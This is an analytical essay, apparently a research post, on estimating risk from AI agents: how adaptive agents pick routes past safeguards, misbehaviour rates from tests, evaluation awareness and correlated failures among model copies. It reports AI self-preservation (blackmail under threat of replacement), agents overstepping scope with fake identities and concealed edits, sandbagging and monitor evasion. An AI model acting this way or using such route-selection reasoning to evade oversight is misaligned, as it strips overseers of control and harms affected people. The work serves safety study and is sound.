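Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. In the main example, an attacker can carry out one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both targets lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. An analyst who looks only at the two chances of success expects plan B and spends the whole budget protecting its target.

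But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether plan B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case he switches to plan A. If he can find out, defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending lightly against both saves 576,000. The analyst estimated both plans' chances of success correctly, but those estimates led to the worse defence because the attacker could learn whether plan B would work before acting.

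If the attacker can research both plans, he attacks only when he knows that one will succeed. The probability of an attack falls to 72%, but every attack succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is also 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who can't do research and tries plan B. Brown and Cox describe the case with research as the one with the lowest risk to the defender, which seems wrong given their own figures. Defenders also get fewer warnings, because attackers who do research first make fewer failed attempts.

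### Three routes past a safeguard

The same reasoning applies to an AI agent with three possible routes past its safeguards. If it tries them, they succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose that in testing the agent made 10% of its attempts by the first route, 30% by the second and 60% by the third. (The figures are invented.) An assessor who treats those shares as fixed, like the ways in which a pump can fail, calculates the chance that an attempt succeeds as follows:

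0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.17

An agent that knows the three probabilities and wants to succeed takes the first route every time, so its chance of success is 0.5. It can do better if each probability reflects the assessor's ignorance about whether a route is open and the agent can check before it commits. If the routes are independent, its chance of success is then the chance that at least one is open, which is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.64.

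| Safeguards | Fixed shares | Agent that chooses the best route | Agent that can also check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| First route hardened to 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Third route closed completely | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

If the agent uses each route a fixed share of the time, closing the third route looks better than hardening the first, because the agent uses the third most. Against an agent that chooses the best route, closing the third achieves nothing. Making the first route ten times harder reduces that agent's chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.2, because it switches to the second route. Hardening the first route further would then have no effect unless someone also hardened the second.

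In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009) contrasted bioterrorists with uncertain hazards such as natural disasters. Parnell warned in Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. The table shows both effects.

### What applies without a plan

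Much of this can happen without scheming. An agent that finds one tool blocked during an ordinary task may try another, so its use of the second depends on whether the first is available, even if it has no hidden goal and doesn't know about the assessment. Training could also produce something similar without any planning by the model. If developers penalise only the misbehaviour their monitor catches, the remaining misbehaviour will tend to be the kind the monitor misses.

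Nor does it take a plan to make pooled records misleading. Brown and Cox imagine a defender whose records show that attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%. The defender therefore strengthens the defences against A. But elite attackers had nearly always used A, and ordinary attackers had nearly always used B. Within each group, B worked about twice as often:

| Attackers | Success with A | Success with B |
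|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |
| All together | 46% | 11% |

Strengthening the defences against A would push both groups towards the method that works better for them. An AI developer could make this mistake by pooling attempts from strong and weak models, or from agents with different levels of access.

Just by persisting, an agent could also find a fourth route that the assessor never listed. This is one reason Wisakanto and colleagues describe a "time-varying failure surface" instead of a set of fixed component failure rates.

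Other parts of the argument apply only to a system that plans around its safeguards. An agent can choose the third-ranked attack for strategic reasons only if it knows the ranking, can predict how its overseers will use it, and has a goal that justifies passing over the higher-ranked attacks. It also needs a lasting goal to wait for a better opportunity, and its success rate would then depend on its patience. Deterrence works only on an agent that cares about the consequences of being caught. Brown and Cox observe that deterrence has no role in PRA for safety systems but is important in security.

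*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) places alignment between the two cases. It argues that researchers must put limits on worst outcomes that are "partly adversarial", which nuclear power and similar industries largely don't face. An assessor may therefore need to include both mistakes and deliberate plans in the same risk model.

### Putting a probability on the goal

One reply to Brown and Cox is to estimate how likely the adversary is to have each possible goal, then assume that it pursues its goal as well as it can. This is the idea behind adversarial risk analysis. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, by Rios and Rios Insua, applies it to decisions such as whether to put undercover marshals on flights. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's goals and beliefs, works out the attacker's best action for each combination, and adds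 up the results. In the paper's example, the defender thinks there is an 80% chance of facing one class of terrorist and a 20% chance of facing another that has different aims and predicts the defender's choice differently.

Paté-Cornell and Guikema had proposed a compromise that makes the probability of each attack proportional to its value to the attacker. Rios and Rios Insua reject it, arguing that an attacker who wants the best result would choose the best attack. If the value of each of the agent's three routes were proportional to its chance of success, the compromise would give a failure probability of 0.375 instead of 0.5.

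Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent has a goal it could advance by getting past its safeguards, and assumes that such an agent would try. The risk from a deliberate attempt is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 0.004 once the developer has hardened the first route. Accidental attempts would need a separate term, for which fixed shares might be reasonable.

Most of the difficulty now lies in estimating the 2%. No record of past cases can supply it, although Paté-Cornell defends using degrees of belief in such situations. For example, a country's stable past may be a poor guide to the risk of revolution, so an analyst has to build the estimate from the factors that could cause one. That is a reasonable defence of giving a number, but an estimate of the probability that a model has hidden goals would have much weaker support than an estimate of the probability that a pump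 fails.

"Best play" is also hard to calculate. The assessor can find the best of the routes on the list, but a more capable system may know a better one. Brown and Cox (2011) made a similar objection in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell had replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and they objected that analysts can't take account of knowledge that only the terrorists have.

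### Modeling both sides

Game theory usually looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone. The standard version assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least that both assign them the same probabilities. Rios and Rios Insua consider this assumption unrealistic for opponents who hide their intentions, and it is no more realistic for a deceptive AI.

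Adversarial risk analysis drops that assumption and analyses the problem only from the defender's side, which requires fewer judgements. For a simple game in which all n players move at once, *Insider threat modeling* (2019) counts n − 1 probability distributions for adversarial risk analysis and n × (n − 1) for the game-theoretic method. With a developer and one agent, that means one distribution instead of two.

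To predict the agent, the developer may have to estimate what the agent expects the developer to do, which depends on what the agent thinks the developer expects, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop this chain of estimates when they run out of information. They use a deliberately vague distribution for the last step, then check whether the answer is sensitive to that choice.

In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied event trees, games and several other methods to one problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found it hard to judge how likely attackers were to make each choice, especially because attackers adapt to the defence. The adversary models split that judgement into smaller ones and showed how the defender's actions changed the risk.

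Adversarial risk analysis still requires some knowledge of the opponent. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) suggests that the method suits a small number of actors whose goals, capabilities and ways of deciding are fairly well known, and that it would be hard to use for opportunistic terrorists. A developer and its own model are a small number of actors, but the developer is still trying to find out what the model's goals are.

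### Assuming the worst about intent

An assessor can avoid the question of goals by assuming that the model will try to do harm and estimating only whether it could and whether the safeguards would stop it. Research on AI control starts from this assumption and designs safeguards meant to work even against a model trying to defeat them. Anthropic's LinuxArena tests of hidden tasks provide evidence for such an estimate because they measure success once the model makes an attempt.

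This removes the least certain input from the calculation. In the three-route example, the assessor would report 0.5 or 0.64 and ask whether the safeguards are good enough for a model that is certain to try. Either figure is a conditional probability, so nobody should compare it with the chance of a reactor accident or add it to other risks as if it were a forecast.

Assuming the worst about a model's intent has major drawbacks when models are capable. Two models with the same skills get the same risk estimate even if one is much more trustworthy, and improving a model's goals can't lower it. A company that relied on this assumption alone might have to withhold a useful model or pay people to review work that was nearly always harmless. Anthropic's case for Mythos 5.1 rests partly on the model's low propensity to cause harm, and an assessor who made this assumption would have to ignore that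 part.

Even if an assessor assumes the worst about a model's motives, the risk estimate still depends on how well testers measure the model's abilities. The estimate will be too low if the model deliberately underperforms or the testers don't find its best strategy.

### Reporting bounds

Brown and Cox prefer to use a set of probabilities compatible with what the defender knows, which they call an uncertainty set. They recommend choosing the defence whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest. In their two-plan example, concentrating the defences on B leaves between 60,000 and 342,000 expected deaths, depending on what the attacker can find out, while splitting them leaves between 120,000 and 144,000. They would therefore split the defences, even though this leaves 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker can't do any research.

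Wisakanto and colleagues use bands for a similar reason and compare them to probability bounds analysis, an established method that works with intervals instead of exact values. For the three routes, an attempt's chance of success could be as low as 0.1, if the agent always used the worst route, or as high as 0.64. Hardening the first route lowers both ends of the range, to 0.05 and 0.32, so the developer can see that the safeguard helps without knowing how the agent chooses.

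Bounds are much less useful for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the chance that the agent makes an attempt could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the overall risk before hardening lies between 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 16. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 1,000 could conclude from that range only that the assessor needs better evidence about the agent's behaviour.

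### An adversary that its overseers can rerun

Brown and Cox's argument is strongest when the attacker knows things that the defender can't find out. An AI developer is in a better position than that defender because it can run the same model from the same starting point a thousand times, then change one safeguard and run it a thousand times more. It can usually erase the model's memory of earlier attempts, and it controls much of what the model can learn about its surroundings. It can also read the model's written reasoning, although that reasoning may not reflect what guides the model's actions.

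Ezell and colleagues' position is more convincing for AI than it was for terrorism. They wanted analysts to reassess the probabilities after each new defence, but admitted that it is "next to impossible" to tell whether terrorists have noticed a defence and adjusted to it. An AI developer can measure this adjustment by hardening one route and counting how often the agent moves to another.

A system that chooses its actions does have a failure probability, in the sense that a given model in a given situation will fail in some share of runs. But that share depends on the situation as well as the model. A pump's failure rate stays much the same when an engineer installs a second pump, whereas a new safeguard may change what an AI agent does. If it does, earlier estimates are out of date, even though the model is the same.

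Repeated runs are good evidence only if the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test, and only for situations that testers have thought to create. Models can also learn about safeguards and their weaknesses from what companies and their reviewers publish, either in training or, for many models, by searching the web. Governments can try to keep a terrorism assessment secret, but AI developers publish theirs partly so that outsiders can check them. Companies redact some passages, but an agent working inside the company may have access to documents that the public never sees.

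A published assessment would not necessarily make a model more dangerous. Brown and Cox suggest that credible information about defences can deter attackers. Whether such information would deter an AI system depends on whether the system takes the risk of getting caught into account. Developers could test this by running the same model with and without access to the assessment.

### Telling a chooser from a noisy component

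A developer could turn the three-route example into an experiment by recording 1,000 attempts, hardening the first route and recording another 1,000. If the agent behaves like a noisy component, roughly 100 attempts will use the first route, 300 the second and 600 the third in both sets. If it chooses the best route, all 1,000 attempts will use the first route before the hardening and the second after it. A real model would probably fall somewhere between, and the assessor could use the size of the shift to judge how far to trust fixed shares.

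A more specific test would change only something that a planner would care about. The developer could tell the agent that reviewers watch one route, without making that route any harder. If the agent's attempts continued as before, that would suggest noise. If they moved to unwatched routes, that would suggest the agent was taking oversight into account. If they stopped altogether, the agent might have read the warning as a request to stay away and obeyed it.

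The options an agent chooses between also matter. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed, its models were skilfully pursuing a goal, so fixed failure rates describe the incidents poorly. But the goal was the assigned exercise, so treating the models as enemies plotting against their developers would also fit poorly. An assessor might do better to ask whether the best way to complete an assigned task involves bypassing a safeguard.

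Errors also look more like noise if they scatter from one run to the next, and more like the result of a goal if they keep serving the same end. Researchers have found that models' errors grow less coherent as the models reason for longer, which favours noise as the explanation.

These tests can more easily show that a model responds to its safeguards than that it doesn't. A shift in the model's attempts shows that the assumption of fixed shares is wrong, but if there is no shift, the model may be noisy, or it may be behaving differently because it detects that it is being tested.

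The assessor may not need to settle the question before acting. In the table, closing the third route is better if the agent is certainly noisy, and hardening the first is better if it certainly chooses. Weighting the two columns by the probability that the agent chooses gives a break-even point of about 5%, above which hardening the first route is better.

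## Measured rates of misbehaviour as inputs to a risk model

An assessor who multiplies capability, propensity and opportunity needs a number for propensity that reflects how often a model would misbehave in real use. Researchers have recorded how models behave in hundreds of thousands of test runs, but these results measure how often the models misbehaved in situations that researchers chose.

### Ten runs out of 122

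In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times on simulated networks, using seven models. To see the models' full abilities, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off their developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

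Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that figure averages over very different models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The intervals in the table are wide because the samples are small. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the intervals assume that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files.

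The conditions were also unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some agents did so even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. An assessor could still use the 21% as the conditional probability that Mythos 5 oversteps on a very hard task with open internet access and no filters. To get a rate for real use, the assessor would also need to know how often real tasks meet those conditions.

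### Scenarios that tempt a model

Unlike AISI, many researchers set out to provoke misbehaviour. In Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests of 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues put models in three simulated workplace scenarios. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, or to corporate espionage when their assigned goals clashed with the company's direction. The researchers reported the changes they had made to the scenarios to bring this behaviour out. Their results show that models can behave this way, but the rate depends partly on how long the researchers kept adjusting the scenarios.

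In *AM-BENCH*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the temptation more realistic by using a theory from criminology that explains fraud by pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. Their 35 scenarios combine five kinds of threat with seven industries. In each scenario, an agent discovers a threat (such as a plan to shut it down) and an opportunity to misbehave while working through two or three routine office tasks. They ran each scenario 25 times on each of ten models, giving 875 responses per model. They then removed the threat, the opportunity or both.

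| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

A table like this is more useful to a risk assessor than a single rate, because each column is a conditional probability. Suppose that 0.1% of GPT-5.4's real tasks contain both a threat and an opportunity, 1% contain only a threat, 1% contain only an opportunity, and the rest contain neither. (These shares are invented.) The overall rate would be:

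0.001 × 0.125 + 0.01 × 0.023 + 0.01 × 0.089 + 0.979 × 0.003 = 0.0042

About 70% of that total comes from the last term, ordinary tasks with no temptation, and its 0.3% rate is the least reliable number in the sum. If Zhang and colleagues ran this condition as often as the main one, 0.3% means about three responses. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged which responses were misaligned. A human expert who checked 105 of its judgements mostly agreed with them, but found that it had often mistaken neutral phrases for malicious ones. A few such errors could account for all three responses. If the true rate on ordinary tasks were zero, the overall rate would fall to about 0.0012, less than a third of the original estimate.

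The 12.5% rate, by contrast, contributes only 3% of the total. Researchers concentrate on tempting scenarios because that's where misbehaviour appears, but a model in general use mostly handles ordinary tasks.

### Changing one condition at a time

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), also at AISI, prefer to measure how much a rate changes when the test conditions change. If a model resists shutdown in a test, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found a prompt that could make it do almost anything. A single rate can't show which explanation is right, but running the same scenario with and without the threat of shutdown gives some evidence.

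Researchers built 11 scenarios in which a model has a chance to do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive can suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. They independently varied 12 features of the scenarios. Six of these, such as whether someone will review the model's actions, were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goal. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant material. They collected 628,653 samples across 23 models.

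The results are odds ratios. A feature with an odds ratio of 2 raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%. Odds ratios are useful in a risk model because an odds ratio of 2 roughly doubles any small rate. An assessor who doesn't know whether a model misbehaves once in a thousand tasks or once in a million can still say that a change would roughly double the risk, provided the effect carries over from the test to real use.

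Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. Telling a model to pursue a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with the goals of the people around it, increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where these features had a clear effect. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. That is some evidence against treating these models as Brown and Cox's attacker, who picks whichever plan will work. But the clues about what would work were often subtle, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't know whether the models understood them.

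Searching for misbehaviour can also distort the measurement. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their scenarios, so they had to revise them. Suppose a team keeps rewriting a scenario with a shutdown threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. The rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the team stopped at a version that happened to produce a high rate. The researchers call this circular analysis. To limit it, they tested each revision on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. This makes the comparisons between features more trustworthy, but they still revised the scenarios until misbehaviour appeared, and it is unclear how far the results apply to natural settings.

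Even a clear effect can have an innocent explanation. Recent Claude models often failed to send an urgent email opposing a purchase when their goals conflicted with those of the people involved, but almost never failed to when there was no conflict. In the transcripts, the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification. The study counts this as unsanctioned behaviour because the user had asked for the email, but an assessor shouldn't enter it in a risk model as an attempt to cause harm.

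### When nothing happens

Suppose that a developer tests a model 10,000 times and sees no harmful behaviour. The propensity isn't necessarily zero. If the true rate is p per run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record is the upper bound at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

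For 10,000 clean test runs, the upper bound on the rate of harmful events is about 0.0003. If people use the model 10 million times under the same conditions, the bound still allows 3,000 harmful events. To reduce that number to one, the developer would need 30 million clean test runs, three times the number of actual uses.

The figure of 0.0003 is an upper bound, not an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower. If an assessor entered it as the model's propensity to misbehave, the input would reflect how much the developer tested, and a developer who tested less would appear to have a more dangerous model.

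The propensity term also depends on scale. The probability that a widely used model ever attempts misbehaviour is close to 1 unless its rate of attempts per use is extremely low. At a rate of one in a million, for example, the chance of at least one attempt in 10 million uses is more than 99.99%. The expected number of attempts, ten in this case, multiplied by the share that safeguards miss is therefore more useful to the assessor.

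If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each, they give good evidence about those scenarios but much weaker evidence about scenarios the developer didn't think of. For new scenarios, the sample size is effectively 100 and the bound is about 3%, so up to about 3% of situations could reliably trigger the harmful behaviour without any of them appearing in the test.

### Using near misses

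Counting harmful outputs misses how close a model may have come to complying with a request it refused. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this with an elicitation probability, the fraction of a model's answers to a given query that would show the unwanted behaviour if the model answered it many times. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

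The highest elicitation probability rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If p is the probability for the worst query in a set, the quantity −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the set becomes ten times larger. Suppose that it is 13.8 for the worst of 100 queries and 9.2 for the worst of 1,000, so that it shrinks by a third each time. (The figures are invented.)

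| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 queries through the model once would almost certainly have seen no misbehaviour. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

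The researchers tested the method by forecasting results they could check. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as a role as a health assistant, and asked it two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They then forecast how often the instructions would lead the model to choose the bad option, using only test sets in which none had done so. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about ten, while those from a simpler statistical method were off by a factor of more than 10,000.

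An error of a factor of ten is tolerable in a risk model that uses broad likelihood bands. But answers to two-option questions may not match what an agent does over hours of work, and Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. For agents, measuring the probabilities would also require a developer to run the same long task many times. Above all, the method assumes that the test queries are drawn from the same population as the real ones. It corrects for the greater number of queries in real use, but not for those queries being of a different kind.

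### Models that recognise a test

The zero-event bound fails in the same way if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use, which could happen if it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Of the models whose reasoning Järviniemi and colleagues could read, the Claude 4.5 models, the newest Claude models in the study, made the most unprompted remarks about being in a test. Evaluation awareness can also grow during training, and in one OpenAI training run it rose from 2% to 20.6%. Such figures probably understate it, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

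The effect on a measured rate depends on how the model behaves in each case:

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs when it recognises a test and in 1% when it doesn't. If the share of runs in which it recognises the test rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 0.98% to 0.81%, although the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed. At a share of 90%, the measured rate would be 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% rate in real use. A developer who saw only the measured rate might conclude that the model had become safer.

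Evaluation awareness could also make test rates too high, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may treat the scenario as a game and misbehave more than it would if it believed the people were real. AISI's July runs gave mixed evidence about whether the agents thought they were in a test. An assessor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by multiplying every test rate by a safety factor.

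Other differences between tests and real use matter too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 recent studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would hold in real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

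A review of 19 studies rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, so it can't be converted into a probability for a risk model. It also doesn't mean that the risk is low, because it reflects weaknesses in the studies more than reassuring results. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence and was also rated weakly plausible, while the two studies of autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions. None of the 19 studies rated highly on whether its findings would hold in real use.

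Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible study of the most dangerous properties could rate highly. Researchers can't, for example, let a model copy itself across the real internet to find out how often it would. AISI's July runs came closer to real conditions than most studies, but only because the agents did something AISI hadn't anticipated. The review also covered only models available up to mid-2025 and chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results over null ones.

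### Incidents without a denominator

Reports from real use avoid the problem of artificial scenarios. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long Term Resilience runs with UK government backing, collects cases with clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year so far. In one, an Australian gym member's AI agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class to give its user the place. In others, AI systems imitated their users' writing style to give themselves permission to act.

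These counts are good evidence that such behaviour happens outside tests, but they aren't rates. The 300 incidents in July would be one in about 33,000 tasks if people ran agents on 10 million tasks that month, or one in about 3.3 million if they ran a billion. Nobody outside the companies knows which is closer. Use of agents may also have grown between June and July, so the rate could have risen by less than the count, or not at all.

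The numerator is uncertain as well. The Observatory relies on people posting incidents on X, and most of the posts come from software developers. Someone has to notice the behaviour, recognise that it matters and write about it in public, so the Observatory says its counts are probably too low. The trend could still be misleading, because the share of incidents that people report can change. For example, the attack on Hugging Face in July may have made people quicker to post about misbehaving agents.

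The companies could supply much of the missing data. They know how many tasks their agents run, and they could search a random sample of transcripts for misbehaviour instead of waiting for complaints. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. A risk assessor would also need the number of tasks run and the share checked.

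### Combining test results into a score

Since no single test gives a usable rate, some researchers combine many. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores a model on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, then multiplies the three scores. These factors resemble those METR and Anthropic use, except that monitoring evasion, the model's ability and willingness to get past a monitor, replaces opportunity. The framework divides the three factors into 13 aspects and measures them with 29 sets of tests. The aspects of motive include self-preservation, power-seeking and excessive eagerness to please.

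They then built 20 scenarios, with 20 versions of each, to test whether the score predicts failures. In each, an agent could pursue a harmful objective inside a contained simulation. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the objective and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, missed it. Across 13 models, the correlation between overall score and average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation in failure rates.

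This is better evidence than a list of alarming examples, because the component tests take fewer resources to run than the long scenarios and still predict which models do worse in them. But the score is not a probability of failure, since the models scored between 0.06 and 0.17 while one, Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 32% of cases. Multiplying the three factors could also mislead if, as described earlier, a hidden condition affects all of them at once. Huang and colleagues leave the interactions between factors to future work.

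Some of the scenarios also push the agent hard towards the harmful act. In one, the instructions tell it to save a copy of malicious code in a hidden folder before deleting the original. In another, they present shutting down rival programs as a normal way to compete for resources. Failures in these scenarios may reflect obedience more than the model's own goals. The score therefore predicts how often a model carries out a harmful plan in a simulation that suggests one, and nobody has tested it against behaviour in real use.

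Huang and colleagues also found that current models often recognise their surroundings but less often act on that knowledge. Situational awareness averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for deliberate underperformance and 0.21 for sabotage. Uuk and colleagues had judged the evidence for situational awareness in older models "weakly implausible", but warned that this verdict depended on how strictly they scored the studies. An assessor's trust in every other test would depend on which result they used.

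### Comparing two rates

Much of this matters less if an assessor uses the rates only to compare models. Suppose a test overstates misbehaviour a thousandfold because its scenarios are far more tempting than real tasks. If it does so equally for two models, the ratio between their test rates equals the ratio between their rates in real use. In AM-Bench, GPT-5.5 misbehaved in 4.2% of responses and GPT-5.4 in 12.5%, so an assessor might estimate that replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 cuts the risk from tempting situations to about a third, without knowing how common those situations are.

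The assumption that the distortion is equal across models is often doubtful. Zhang and colleagues found that no two models were vulnerable to the same pattern of threats, so a different mix of scenarios could change the ranking. If the newer model also recognises tests more often, some of its improvement may disappear in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues were more confident in their results for individual models than in comparisons between models, which differ in training, ability and awareness of their situation.

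The assumption is easier to defend when the model stays the same and only one condition changes, such as its instructions, permissions or monitor. Researchers have also compared models before and after training against scheming, but this training changes the model itself and may change how well it recognises a test.

A regulator can't judge from a comparison whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because a third of an unknown number is still unknown. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by measuring how far misbehaviour rates in tests differ from those in real use. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or small trial releases. If a model misbehaved in 1% of invented scenarios and in one in 100,000 real tasks from the past, the developer would have a first estimate of the difference, a factor of 1,000. This works for misbehaviour common enough to appear in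 past records, such as deleting a failing test. There may be no such records of attempts to escape from the company's servers.

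## Copies of one model failing together

A developer who knew exactly how often a model misbehaves in real use would still need to know whether the cases happen separately or together. At a rate of one attempt per million uses, the developer would expect ten attempts in 10 million uses, but they might come weeks apart or all on the same afternoon in the same network.

Failures can realistically cluster because a company that runs a thousand agents is usually running one model a thousand times. The copies have the same weights (the numbers set during training), so they share every flaw. Their behavior differs only because each copy picks its words partly at random and has its own task and surroundings. They often also receive the same instructions, use the same tools and can read what other copies write. A model can also influence its successors by writing code or training data that developers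 use to build them.

### Backup generators and the beta factor

Nuclear engineers faced this problem with backup equipment. If the generators in the earlier example failed independently, a plant with three would lose them all one time in 1,000, and a plant with six one time in a million. But a common cause, such as contaminated fuel or a technician who repeats one mistake on every machine, can disable them all, so adding generators reduces the risk less than this calculation implies. Such failures are too rare for a plant to have records of every combination of failed generators.

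In the 1970s, analysts therefore introduced the beta-factor model, which needs only one extra number. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause striking all similar components at once. If each component fails with probability Q, the chance that all n fail is:

P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

With Q and β both at 0.1, a plant with three generators loses all of them about 1.07% of the time, and a plant with six loses all of them about 1% of the time, so doubling the number barely reduces the chance of losing them all. Engineers typically use betas between 1% and 10% for hardware. The two generators in the earlier example, which shared a fuel tank, had a beta of about 50%.

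### A thousand copies

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a 0.001 chance of taking some harmful action within a given period.

| β | At least one copy acts | At least 100 copies act | Average number that act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.63 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1 (one shared cause) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

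The average number of copies that misbehave is one in every row, so multiplying it by the harm of a single act gives the same risk each time. That is correct only if a thousand copies acting together do exactly a thousand times as much harm as one. A security team that can shut down one misbehaving agent may be unable to stop a thousand, and a thousand may do things that no single copy could. But independent copies are more dangerous if one success is enough to cause a disaster, as it might be when a model copies itself out of the company. If every attempt succeeded, a thousand independent copies would have a 63% chance of causing the disaster, compared with 0.1% if they could only act together.

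A developer would struggle to tell the top two rows apart from experience. With β at 0.01, it would see about as many isolated incidents as if the copies were independent, and it would have no warning of the 1 in 100,000 chance that all thousand act at once.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a technical report by OpenAI, both published in August, describe what followed. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced the METR account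 after six days at OpenAI.

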